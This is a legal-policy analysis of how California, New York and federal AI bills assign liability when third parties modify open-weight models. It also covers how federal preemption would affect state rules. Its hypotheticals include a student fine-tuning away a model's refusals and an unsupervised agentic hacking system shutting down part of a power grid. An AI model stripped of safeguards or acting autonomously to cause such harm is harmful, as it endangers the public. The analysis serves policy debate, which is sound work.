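The test in SB 53 is probably easier to meet than SB 1047's. A person can "contribute" to something that would have happened anyway, whereas "enabled" suggests that it depended on their help. SB 53 requires the risk to be foreseeable and material, but the harm need not be probable. In New York, the change therefore means that large developers must consider some third-party harms that the original clause would have excluded, but they may release the model even if those risks are unreasonable.

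SB 1047 and SB 53 also exclude some harms that a model might otherwise seem to have caused.

| Type of exclusion | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, as passed | SB 53 and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | Information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models and their derivatives | None | Information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from something other than a foundation model |
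| Combination with other software | Harm where the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause or enable it | None | Harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

An important difference between the public-information exclusions in SB 1047 and SB 53 is whether other AI models count as public sources. Under SB 1047, a model too small to be a covered model could have counted. If a small open-weight model already explained how to make a certain poison, the original developer might have escaped responsibility for the same explanation. SB 53 disregards all foundation models, whatever their size, so an explanation does not become "public" merely because other general-purpose models give it too. This resembles the baseline in Meta's framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the public-information exclusion among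 the changes lawmakers made to address opposition to SB 53.

The form of the information also matters. Suppose the facts needed for a weapon are scattered across fifty research papers, and a model turns them into a plan and corrects the user's mistakes. The plan probably isn't available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", so SB 53's exclusion would not apply. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that the facts were all public, but a court would have had to decide whether an ordinary person could reasonably have found and understood them. That exclusion was for recipes that are "easily googleable", according to the section-by-section summary. Both exclusions cover only information the model provides, so neither helps a developer when the harm comes from what the model does, such as breaking into computers.

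These exclusions were less necessary in the original RAISE Act. If attackers could have found the same recipe in a library, the model hardly "materially enabled" the attack and was probably not a substantial factor in it either.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has the same exclusions as California's SB 53 but describes dangerous help with weapons differently. SB 53 requires "expert-level assistance", while the House bill requires "assistance that is not publicly available". This wording does not rule out other AI models as public sources. If a competitor had already published a model that gave the same help, A could argue that the assistance was publicly available and that its own model therefore posed no catastrophic risk of this kind. The bill's separate exclusion does not count foundation models as public sources, which suggests that the sponsors did not intend this loophole. Repeating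 the phrase "from a source other than a foundation model" in the weapons category would close it.

SB 1047's exclusion for other software had a different flaw. It depended on whether the model had contributed to the *other software's* ability to do harm. If A's model did all the damage and the software connected to it did nothing, the model had not improved the software's ability, so the literal wording excluded the harm. A court would hardly have accepted that reading. SB 53 avoids the problem by referring to the model's contribution to the harm.

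### Three cases

In each of these cases, A has published its model's weights and a third party has changed a copy.

- **Safeguards removed.** A student fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests, then posts it online. Terrorists use it to make and release a pathogen that kills 150 people. The knowledge they needed was already in A's model.
- **Ability added.** A biotechnology company trains a copy on unpublished laboratory records, which teach it how to make a pathogen more contagious. A's model could not have explained this. Terrorists steal the new version and use it to kill 150 people.
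- **Part of a larger system.** A criminal builds an automated hacking system. An altered copy of A's model plans each attack, another company's model writes the code and ordinary software scans for weaknesses. With nobody supervising it, the system shuts down part of California's power grid and causes $1.2 billion in damage.

| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, as passed | SB 53 and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
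| Safeguards removed | Critical harm if the terrorists would have failed without A's model | Critical harm only if the attack was a probable consequence of the release and reasonably preventable | Catastrophic risk if the attack was foreseeable |
| Ability added | Unclear, because A supplied only general ability | Probably not critical harm | Unclear, for the same reason as under SB 1047 |
| Part of a larger system | Critical harm if A's model made a material difference | Unclear, because the three conditions may apply to the criminal | Catastrophic risk if the attack was foreseeable and A's model contributed materially |

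#### Safeguards removed

This is the simplest case, because the student added no knowledge to the model and only removed its refusals. Under SB 1047, A's responsibility would have depended on the care it took before release. If A had published the model after its own tests revealed the danger, it would probably have violated the bill. If careful tests had wrongly suggested that the model could not help with such an attack, A would have had a good defense, even though its model enabled the attack.

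Under the original RAISE Act, the result could have depended on whether the court examined the student's conduct or the terrorists'. A could easily foresee the student's conduct but might not have thought a terrorist attack probable. The clause referred to the person who *inflicted* the harm, which suggests the terrorists, but it did not address cases where one person alters the model and another uses it.

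SB 53 has no such clause, so the involvement of the student and the terrorists does not by itself prevent the harm from being traced to A. If the attack was a foreseeable and material risk, A's framework should have covered it. After the attack, A would have to report the harm if the altered copy still counted as one of its models.

#### Ability added

A's model still contributed the ability to read the laboratory records, connect them with ordinary biology and explain the result to someone with little training. But the computer that ran the model also contributed, and nobody would hold its manufacturer responsible for the attack. The distinction between these contributions depends on the word "materially", and none of the measures specifies whether a base developer must have supplied the dangerous ability itself or whether it is enough to have supplied the general ability that made the new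 training effective.

Under SB 1047, a court could at least have started with the but-for test. A's release was probably a but-for cause if only A's model was strong enough to learn from the records, but probably not if the company could have trained several other open-weight models to do the same thing. If the company's training had passed both of SB 1047's thresholds for fine-tuning, the company would have had its own duty of care, though A would still have had to consider the risk in its safety protocol.

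Under the original RAISE Act, A, the original developer, would probably have had a defense. It is hard to argue that the theft of a specialized model trained on secret records was a probable consequence of publishing a general model, and A could have done little to prevent the theft except withhold the general model's weights.

Under SB 53, the outcome depends largely on what A should have foreseen. OpenAI and Meta have both treated further training in a dangerous field as something to test before an open-weight release, which makes it harder for A to claim that nobody could have expected such training. But A could test only with data it could obtain, and the secret records might have taught the model far more than A's test data did. If only the company's own compute counts, the company is unlikely to be a frontier developer, so A's framework may be the only public document that has to consider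 this risk.

#### Part of a larger system

Here the result depends on what A's model did in the system. If it chose the targets and planned the attack, it contributed materially under both SB 1047 and SB 53. If it only wrote the criminal's progress reports, both exclusions for other software would protect A. Cases between these are harder, such as when A's model summarized scan results that the other model could have read itself. The other company's model may also have contributed materially. One developer's contribution does not cancel the other's, so both might have to report the incident.

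The original RAISE Act is difficult to apply here because the criminal deliberately started the system but took no part in the attack. A court could have treated the criminal as the person who inflicted the harm, and the three conditions would then have applied. Or it could have found that the system inflicted the harm on its own, and the only test would then have been whether A caused or materially enabled the harm. The act did not specify whether starting an autonomous system counts as an intervention.

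If the criminal checks and approves every step instead of leaving the system to run, the attack would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, even with the same $1.2 billion in damage. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when a model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and its weapons category does not include cyber weapons. A would therefore not have to report the attack as harm from a catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered it if A's model had given precise instructions for the attack on the grid. The FRONTIER Act could cover it too, because it adds cyber weapons to the weapons category, but only if the model's help was not publicly available.

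## Civil liability for harm done with a modified model

None of the enacted transparency laws compensates the victims of a catastrophe. If terrorists use an altered copy of company A's model to kill 150 people, the families have to sue under other laws. A negligence claim succeeds if the defendant failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the harm. Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product pay for injuries the defect causes. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and, in many states, to defective products.

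Each kind of claim against A would face problems. A could answer a negligence claim by pointing out that a student removed the model's refusals and that terrorists carried out the attack. A product liability claim would first require a court to accept that a file of weights is a product. Courts have begun to treat AI systems as products, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, which cites a decision allowing a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. That decision did not find Character.AI liable, and the suit concerned the company's own service, not a copy that a stranger had changed. A claim based on abnormally dangerous activity would require a court to put publishing weights in the same class as blasting.

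Some officials would leave these questions to the courts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But that principle doesn't establish who created a model that one company trained and another altered. Several recent proposals are meant to settle this, and some would make the base developer responsible for other people's versions in more cases than SB 1047 would have.

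### The ARCH Act's chain of development

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published model bills on liability that any state legislature could adopt. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare the training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and damage can add up over twelve months, whereas SB 53's thresholds apply to a single incident.

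Liability attaches to every frontier developer in the "chain of development". The chain consists of the frontier developers whose work on the model, or on any model it came from, contributed to the abilities or the deployment setup behind the harm. It expressly includes:

- the developer of a base model that someone else changed through fine-tuning, distillation, retrieval augmentation (letting a model consult outside documents) or other later modification;
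- any developer that carried out material fine-tuning or otherwise increased the model's abilities;
- any developer that released the weights that made the harmful deployment possible.

A developer is dismissed from the case only if its contribution was so remote from the harm that no reasonable judge or jury could call it a proximate cause, meaning one close enough for the law to assign responsibility.

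Under SB 1047, start-up C, which fine-tuned A's model with 4×10^25 FLOP, would have taken over responsibility for its version. Under the ARCH Act, A stays in the chain of liability however much C modifies the model. C does not enter the chain because a frontier developer must have "conducted or directed" a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. The institute put that number in square brackets, so a legislature could choose another.

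SB 1047 did not cover the model that start-up D distilled from A's, but the ARCH Act lists distillation among the ways one model can come from another. D's model took only 2×10^25 FLOP, but it could still be a "frontier AI model", because the bill defines that term by what a model can do, with no compute test. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the covered models as trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the bill applies that threshold only to the developer. A could therefore be strictly liable for a catastrophe caused by D's model, even if D had gathered A's outputs without permission, unless a court found A's contribution too remote.

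### A base developer and a small fine-tuner

Under the bill, A is liable for all the harm from the attack, which killed more than 100 people, and the student who removed the refusals from A's model owes nothing. The student's fine-tuning cost a few hundred dollars, far below the threshold, so the student is not a frontier developer. It is no defense that A tested fine-tuned copies carefully before release, found no danger and followed its published framework. SB 1047 would have given A a good defense on those facts.

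If two frontier developers are in the chain, they are jointly and severally liable, so the victims can collect the full amount from either one. Suppose E, which has trained its own frontier model, fine-tunes A's weights and publishes the result, and a criminal uses E's version to do $1.2 billion in damage. The victims may sue A alone. If the court decides that A is 25 percent responsible, A can recover $900 million from E. If E is bankrupt, A bears the whole loss, which is 60 percent of its annual revenue. To divide the loss, the court would consider how much each company contributed to the dangerous abilities and to the setup in which the harm occurred, and how close each company's actions were to the harm.

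The act allows A to seek this kind of contribution only from other responsible developers. It does not prevent A or the victims from suing the student under ordinary law, but the student probably could not pay $1.2 billion.

### The five-year rule for released weights

Under a separate rule in the ARCH Act for open-weight releases, a developer that releases weights is strictly liable for all "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or from any model derived from them, that occurs within five years of the release. If the developer publishes the weights on 1 March 2027 and a stranger finishes an altered version in 2031, the developer is liable for that version only until March 2032.

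It isn't clear whether this rule limits A's liability or adds to it. The general rule makes a developer liable for all catastrophic harm that its model causes, even if the harm was unforeseeable, and sets no time limit. The chain of development expressly includes companies that release weights, so victims of an attack in the sixth year could rely on the general rule. A would reply that a specific rule for released weights normally takes priority over a general one, and that the five-year period would otherwise be pointless. A probably has the better argument, and the institute's summary presents five years as the period of responsibility. But a bill that could cost a company billions of dollars should be explicit on this point. The open-weight rule also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term that the bill never defines and that seems left over from an earlier draft.

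If the rule is a limit, it treats open-weight developers somewhat more gently than companies that sell access to their models. There is a reasonable case for this, because a developer cannot update or withdraw a file that other people hold, and after five years newer models will probably have made the old one unimportant to an attacker. The limit would also give a company a date after which it could stop setting aside money for a release.

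The requirement that harm be foreseeable would probably not help A in the student's case, since developers know that people remove refusals from open models. It would matter more in the earlier example of a biotechnology company that trained a copy of A's model on secret laboratory records. A could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would learn from those records. If that argument failed, A would be strictly liable. The biotechnology company, which supplied the dangerous knowledge and let terrorists steal the result, would owe nothing under the act, though the families could still sue it for negligence.

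### The exemption and the ban on indemnity clauses

The act exempts everyone in the chain except frontier developers. Its examples include companies that host or deploy a model, developers that build it into other products, resellers, cloud providers, ordinary users, suppliers of datasets and tools, and universities. To be exempt, a party must not be under common control with a frontier developer, so that developer could not escape liability by releasing its models through a subsidiary.

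Contracts cannot undo the exemption. The act would void any clause requiring a person other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer, meaning cover its losses, for liability under the act. A frontier developer therefore could not publish its weights under a license that made every fine-tuner reimburse it for that liability. SB 1047 had a similar provision. The institute argues that frontier companies now use such contracts to pass liability to small businesses that can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

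The ban is too broad as written, because a liability insurance policy is also a contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one. Read literally, the act would void A's insurance against the harms for which it makes A strictly liable. A court would probably avoid that result, because the bill's findings concern contracts with downstream businesses. Insurance matters here because a catastrophe could easily cost more than A is worth, and once A is bankrupt, greater liability neither deters A nor pays victims. Insurance is the usual answer to this problem, but the act does not require developers to carry any.

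### Reasons for and against strict liability

The institute compares frontier AI to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, where some risk remains even after every reasonable precaution. It also argues that victims cannot realistically prove negligence or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. Strict liability removes the need to prove either and gives developers a reason to make a model safe before release.

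The argument about evidence is weaker for open models than for closed ones, because the victims' experts can download A's weights, remove the refusals and measure what the model does. It still has some force because they can't see what A knew when it published the weights, which is what a negligence case would largely be about.

A more serious difficulty is that strict liability works partly by making companies do less of a dangerous activity or do it somewhere safer. A blasting company can use smaller charges or work farther from houses, and a company that sells access to a model can screen customers, raise prices to cover its risks or stop the service. Developer A can do none of this after publishing weights, so the rule would affect only the decision to publish. Developer A would also bear the whole cost of a catastrophe, while much of the benefit of an open model goes to researchers and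 start-ups that pay the developer nothing. It might therefore withhold a model whose total benefits exceeded its risks. The act would spare start-ups from liability but could deprive them of the models they build on, which was also the main open-source objection to SB 1047.

Supporters can answer that without such a rule, victims bear losses that A chose to impose on them. They can also point out that the act does not forbid any release. A company confident that its model cannot help cause a catastrophe would expect to pay nothing.

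### The product-liability model bill

The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers far more kinds of harm but requires victims to prove more. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so a single injured person could sue, but they would have to show that the model was defective.

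Under this bill, a third party that makes a "substantial alteration" to a model replaces the base developer as the manufacturer with respect to a harm if the alteration is the proximate cause of that harm. The alteration must have materially changed the model's abilities, behavior or risks in a way that the base developer could not reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model. The base developer has to prove both the alteration and its role in the harm.

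For open weights, routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, nor does any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Removing refusals is such a change, so A would almost certainly remain the manufacturer after the student's alteration. A might not remain the manufacturer after the biotechnology company's alteration, if A could show that the secret records changed the model in ways that no one would have expected. SB 1047's test depended on how much computing power a modifier had used. Under this test, only a surprising change could shift responsibility away from A, however much or little computing power it took.

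The families would still have to prove a defect. The bill lists factors for courts to consider, and several concern later modification:

- whether the developer's risk management covered downstream fine-tuning;
- whether the model's safeguards were reasonably robust against someone removing its safety training;
- whether independent testers tried to remove the safeguards, if the company had released the weights or might do so;
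- whether the developer tested again after a material change.

Developers would have to keep testing records for at least six years, and if the records were missing, a court could assume that their contents would have hurt the developer's case. Under this bill, as under SB 53, A would not have to test a fine-tuned copy, but the failure to test could become evidence against it in a lawsuit. Following industry practice would not be a complete defense, so A could lose because its model's safeguards did not survive fine-tuning, even if no developer knew how to make safeguards that would.

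The product-liability bill also treats the small fine-tuner differently from the ARCH Act. Developers, distributors and deployers would all be jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model, to the extent that their own conduct was a proximate cause. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a model or makes it available, so the student could be liable for posting the altered copy. The student might also count as a frontier developer. In the ARCH Act, a frontier developer must have conducted a training run above the threshold *and* develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The product-liability bill has "or" in place of "and", so meeting either condition is enough. On a literal reading, a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers "controls" a frontier model and is one of its manufacturers. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since the bill's findings describe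 a small number of developers, and changing "or" to "and" would fix it.

The bill would apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the model. A company could become liable for weights that it published years before the law existed and cannot recall. Liability cannot improve those past decisions, but it would compensate people who might otherwise receive nothing. The bill does not have the ARCH Act's insurance problem, because it bans indemnity clauses only when the promise comes from another party in the value chain, meaning the companies and people who develop, distribute and use the model.

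### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a broader product liability bill, predates both of these. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It covers AI systems of every size. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express warranty, or distributing a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Only the last is strict liability.

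The bill makes a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer "substantially modifies" the system. It also protects the original developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. The original developer would lose that protection if a flaw in its own model had contributed to the harm, and the protection does not cover claims that the original developer was careless.

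A modification is substantial only if it changes the system's purpose, function, design or use and the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Oddly, if A's license for an open model permits every kind of modification, the student's change is not substantial, because A authorized it. A then cannot use the change as a defense, and the student is not liable for having made it. Banning the removal of safeguards would hardly help A, since A could still reasonably anticipate that someone would ignore the ban. The student might, however, be liable for intentionally misusing the model, or for designing a new version of it, because the bill treats fine-tuning as part of design.

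| | ARCH Act | Product-liability model bill | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the families must prove against A | A's model caused a catastrophe; for released weights, a foreseeable one within five years | A defect in the model caused the harm | Careless design or warnings, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect caused the harm |
| Whether the student's change protects A | No, if the resulting harm was foreseeable | No, because A should have known that the release would enable it | Probably not, because A could have anticipated it |
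| Whether the student is liable under the measure | No | Yes, if the model was defective and the student's conduct was a proximate cause | Uncertain |

Under one provision of the bill, a deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer if a victim cannot get compensation from the developer because it is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction. An American start-up that offers a fine-tuned version of a Chinese open-weight model could therefore have to pay for flaws it did not create. To reduce this risk, the bill requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States before offering their systems there, but this would not help if the developer ignored the requirement or could not pay.

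Much of the sponsors' case concerns chatbots that harm children. Durbin argued in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley) that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety. Bexis (2025), writing on the Drug and Device Law blog, objected that the bill's findings probably alluded to lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. That is a fair criticism of the findings, but it doesn't show that the rules are wrong. A draft Senate bill of March 2026 would also treat deployers who substantially modify a system as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

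### Bills about agents

By autumn 2026, attention in Congress had turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a computer on its own. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable.

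Hawley argued for new rules at a hearing on 30 September, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

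Making operators liable lets victims sue a third party who alters a model and runs it as an agent. The rule for developers is harder to apply to open-weight models. If a developer trains such a model to refuse hacking tasks and a student removes the refusals in an afternoon, a court would have to decide whether a limit that weak was ever reasonable. If it was not, the developer would have had to remove the hacking skill, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data, or keep the weights private.

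Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to harms caused by developers' own agents. That plainly covers a company that rents out its agent, but it is less obvious that an agent is still the developer's own when someone else has fine-tuned the developer's weights, added software and put the agent to work.

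Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the defense for both A and the student, but it does not decide how much each should pay. A can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that releasing the model did not cause it, or that the student was at fault.

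### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of a bill named the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text. The announcement from Sara Jacobs's office lists safety frameworks, incident reports, greater transparency, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy added that an outside reviewer would check companies' work and that companies should be able to show they had done the necessary work before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

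The announcement does not mention derivatives or lawsuits by victims, so it neither supports nor refutes the charge that the act would make AI laboratories liable for versions that other people fine-tune later. A civil penalty is a payment to the government for breaking a rule, so it could depend on what happens to a modified copy only if one of the rules did, for example by requiring developers to guard against later fine-tuning.

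The sponsors also do not describe a licensing system, in which a developer would need permission before every release. Emergency authority lets officials intervene when a model poses a serious and immediate danger, but otherwise the developer can release it. Requiring developers to satisfy an outside reviewer before release could work much like requiring permission if an unfavorable review blocked the release. If the reviewer only reported its findings, the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

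### Proposals to protect developers

Other legislators want to reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in 2025. It covers errors that arise when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI in their work. As introduced, the bill would give qualifying developers immunity from state-law claims over such errors. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and key design specifications, PYMNTS reports.

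Lummis argued that professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give, and that publishing the specifications would let them understand the tools they choose. According to NBC News, the immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill also denies immunity for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use. It would not cover a terrorist attack carried out with an altered model.

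Modification weakens Lummis's argument even in the cases the bill is meant to cover. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a developer's model on its discharge summaries, and the new version starts to leave out drug allergies. A doctor relies on a summary and a patient is hurt. The developer's published specifications describe the model before the hospital changed it, so reading them would not have warned the doctor. It might still be right to excuse the developer, but the reason would be that the hospital introduced the fault, and ordinary law already allows the developer to argue that.

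As introduced, Illinois's 2026 bill SB 3444 would protect a frontier developer from liability for disasters on the scale of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and transparency report. In July, Illinois enacted a separate frontier bill, SB 315.

The case for protecting developers from liability is strongest when a third party deliberately misuses a model. The White House's legislative framework would also spare developers responsibility in that situation, according to The Fulcrum. A company can plan for rules it knows in advance, but a jury may decide years later that its precautions were inadequate. Supporters can also argue that one ruinous verdict could end open releases in the United States while foreign companies kept publishing similarly capable models.

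But if developers lost immunity only when they were reckless, testing would be legally risky. If A fine-tunes a copy before release, finds that it gives competent help with a biological weapon and publishes the weights anyway, the families have strong evidence of recklessness. If A never runs the test, they have to prove that A consciously ignored a danger it had not measured. A legislature could avoid this problem by granting immunity only to developers that run a specified test on a fine-tuned copy and publish the results.

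## Federal preemption and what it leaves to the states

Federal law might already bar a state from adopting one of these liability rules. It overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states in advance from regulating a subject by passing a preemption clause. Such a clause usually comes with a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that remain valid.

None of the three state frontier laws requires the developer of a base model to take care over versions that other people make, so preemption would not remove such a duty, but it could stop a state from creating one. If Congress barred the states from regulating derivative models and wrote no rule of its own, the gap would last until Congress or a federal agency filled it.

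Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have published two preemption clauses, seven weeks apart, and they would leave the states very different powers over modified models.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would cover models of every size and laws already in force. It would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

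The House draft defines "development" as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It adds that anyone who fine-tunes an existing model "is a developer of that fine-tuned artificial intelligence model". Dean Ball's model statute uses almost the same sentence to identify who is responsible for each version. In the House draft, the sentence also helps to shield fine-tuners from state regulation.

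The savings clause preserves laws of general applicability and "any remedy existing under the common law of any State". It also preserves state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including the distribution and use of products derived from it.

That last exception is hard to apply to open-weight models. When a student fine-tunes a copy of company A's published model, A has already deployed its model, but the student has not yet deployed the new version. The student's work is therefore both "development" of the new model and an activity after the deployment of A's. The draft doesn't settle the point, but a court would probably treat the work as development, since the sentence about fine-tuners would otherwise do little for anyone who works with published weights.

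Courts would also have to interpret "specifically regulating". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the phrase appears in no existing preemption statute. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than how its drafters labelled it, relying partly on the Supreme Court case *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Court held that federal law displaced the ban because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate.

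Under that approach, the draft would reach well beyond frontier safety. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems for certain harmful purposes, and perhaps many state laws on chatbots and children. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could displace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Some of their provisions might survive, such as a duty to report an incident a year after release, because it appears to regulate what happens after deployment.

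### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause. Under section 9 of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, states could not impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, whether to the public or to a state;
- audits, assessments and certification by anyone other than the developer, where they concern catastrophic risks;
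- reports to government about safety incidents and similar events.

The savings clause covers generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", laws protecting minors, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI. States could also regulate deployers and users, "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" regarding training, evaluation or release. Section 9 has no expiry date.

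Rep. Trahan's office says the preemption clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies" and is aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives the purpose as replacing a patchwork of state rules with a uniform national standard. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties, but those duties do not include a duty of care over versions modified by third parties.

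The word "new" can be read in two ways. If it means obligations created after the federal act, California could keep enforcing SB 53 but could not extend it. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, California could enforce only the parts of SB 53 that match them. Neither reading fits the sponsors' stated aim very well, and deleting the word would make the clause clearer.

A more important mismatch affects modified models. The federal duties fall on frontier developers, but section 9 protects any "artificial intelligence developer", which includes any entity that trains or owns a model for its own use or for others. Section 9 would therefore protect start-up C, the heavy fine-tuner from the earlier example, even though on the own-compute reading C would have no federal duty to publish anything about its model. California could not extend SB 53's disclosure duties to C, even if its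 Department of Technology recommended a definition that covered heavy modifiers. Congress could avoid this by limiting section 9 to developers that have duties under the act.

### Four state rules under the two clauses

If Oregon wanted to address modified models, it could require base developers to test altered copies, make those developers pay for harm, regulate fine-tuners, or leave the matter to ordinary lawsuits.

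| Oregon rule | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| A base developer must test fine-tuned copies before releasing a model | Barred for three years | Probably allowed, but Oregon could not require publication or an outside audit |
| A base developer is strictly liable for catastrophic harm from derivatives | Uncertain | Probably allowed |
| A fine-tuner must keep a model's safeguards working | Probably barred for three years | Probably allowed |
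| An injured person sues the base developer for negligence | Allowed | Probably allowed |

#### Testing before release

The Great American AI Act draft plainly blocks the testing rule, because it defines development to include evaluating a model before deployment. Oregon might rewrite the rule as a condition on distribution, so that nobody could publish weights in the state without first testing a fine-tuned copy. The savings clause preserves distribution, among other subjects. But the condition would work as a command to test, much as the pork ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, and Bullock's analysis suggests it would fail.

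Oregon could still require A to act after release, for example by warning the public about a dangerous version that someone had posted. But a developer can do least about an open-weight model once it is released, and the draft would stop Oregon from regulating the tests that might have persuaded A to keep the weights private.

The FRONTIER Act would displace the transparency laws that followed SB 1047 but leave room for much of what Governor Newsom vetoed. On the wording of section 9, Oregon could require a developer to fine-tune its own model and study the outcome, because such a rule does not require the developer to disclose anything, hire an auditor or report an incident. Oregon could apparently even revive SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

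Oregon would have difficulty enforcing the rule. It could not make A publish the results or routinely send them to the state, since both are disclosures. It also could not require A's model to pass an outside evaluation or obtain a certificate before release. The state would have to rely on whistleblowers, or on a subpoena under its general powers of investigation. A might object even to the subpoena, because section 9 covers assessment of a developer's compliance by any person "other than its developer", which could include a state official.

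A could also challenge the rule itself. The savings clause protects state laws on deployers and users only if those laws impose no obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release, which suggests that Congress meant to keep those subjects for itself. Oregon would answer that the clause only limits which laws it protects and does not ban the rest. Oregon has the better argument on the text, and the summary from Trahan's office supports it. A court could still find that the rule obstructed the federal scheme, because federal law can displace a state law that no preemption clause mentions.

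#### Strict liability for derivatives

A liability statute like the ARCH Act, which covers both training and release, would probably survive only in part under the Great American AI Act draft. A penalty on training looks like regulation of development, but release is deployment, and the draft preserves laws that apply "upon or after" deployment. Oregon would have a better chance of avoiding preemption if it attached liability only to release.

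The protection for common-law remedies would help less, because a new statute is not a common-law remedy. It would matter if Oregon's courts, without a statute, decided that publishing dangerous weights was an abnormally dangerous activity. A would argue that no such remedy was "existing" when Congress acted. The victims would reply that strict liability for dangerous activities is old and that the court had only applied it to something new.

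Strict liability is easier to defend under section 9 of the FRONTIER Act. A strict liability statute would target AI developers, so the exception for generally applicable laws would not protect it, but it would hardly need the exception because paying victims is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Oregon would have to be more careful with a statute like the Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill, under which courts consider whether independent testers tried to remove a model's safeguards. A developer could attack that factor as an indirect requirement to hire outside testers.

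#### Duties on fine-tuners

The Great American AI Act draft would probably prevent Oregon from regulating how the student fine-tunes A's model. The draft's federal duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so for three years neither Oregon nor the federal government would regulate the alteration. Oregon might still be able to forbid people from posting copies after removing the refusals. The student could obey that ban by keeping the copy private, so it is more plausibly a rule about distribution than the testing condition is. Oregon could also punish anyone who used the copy to commit a crime.

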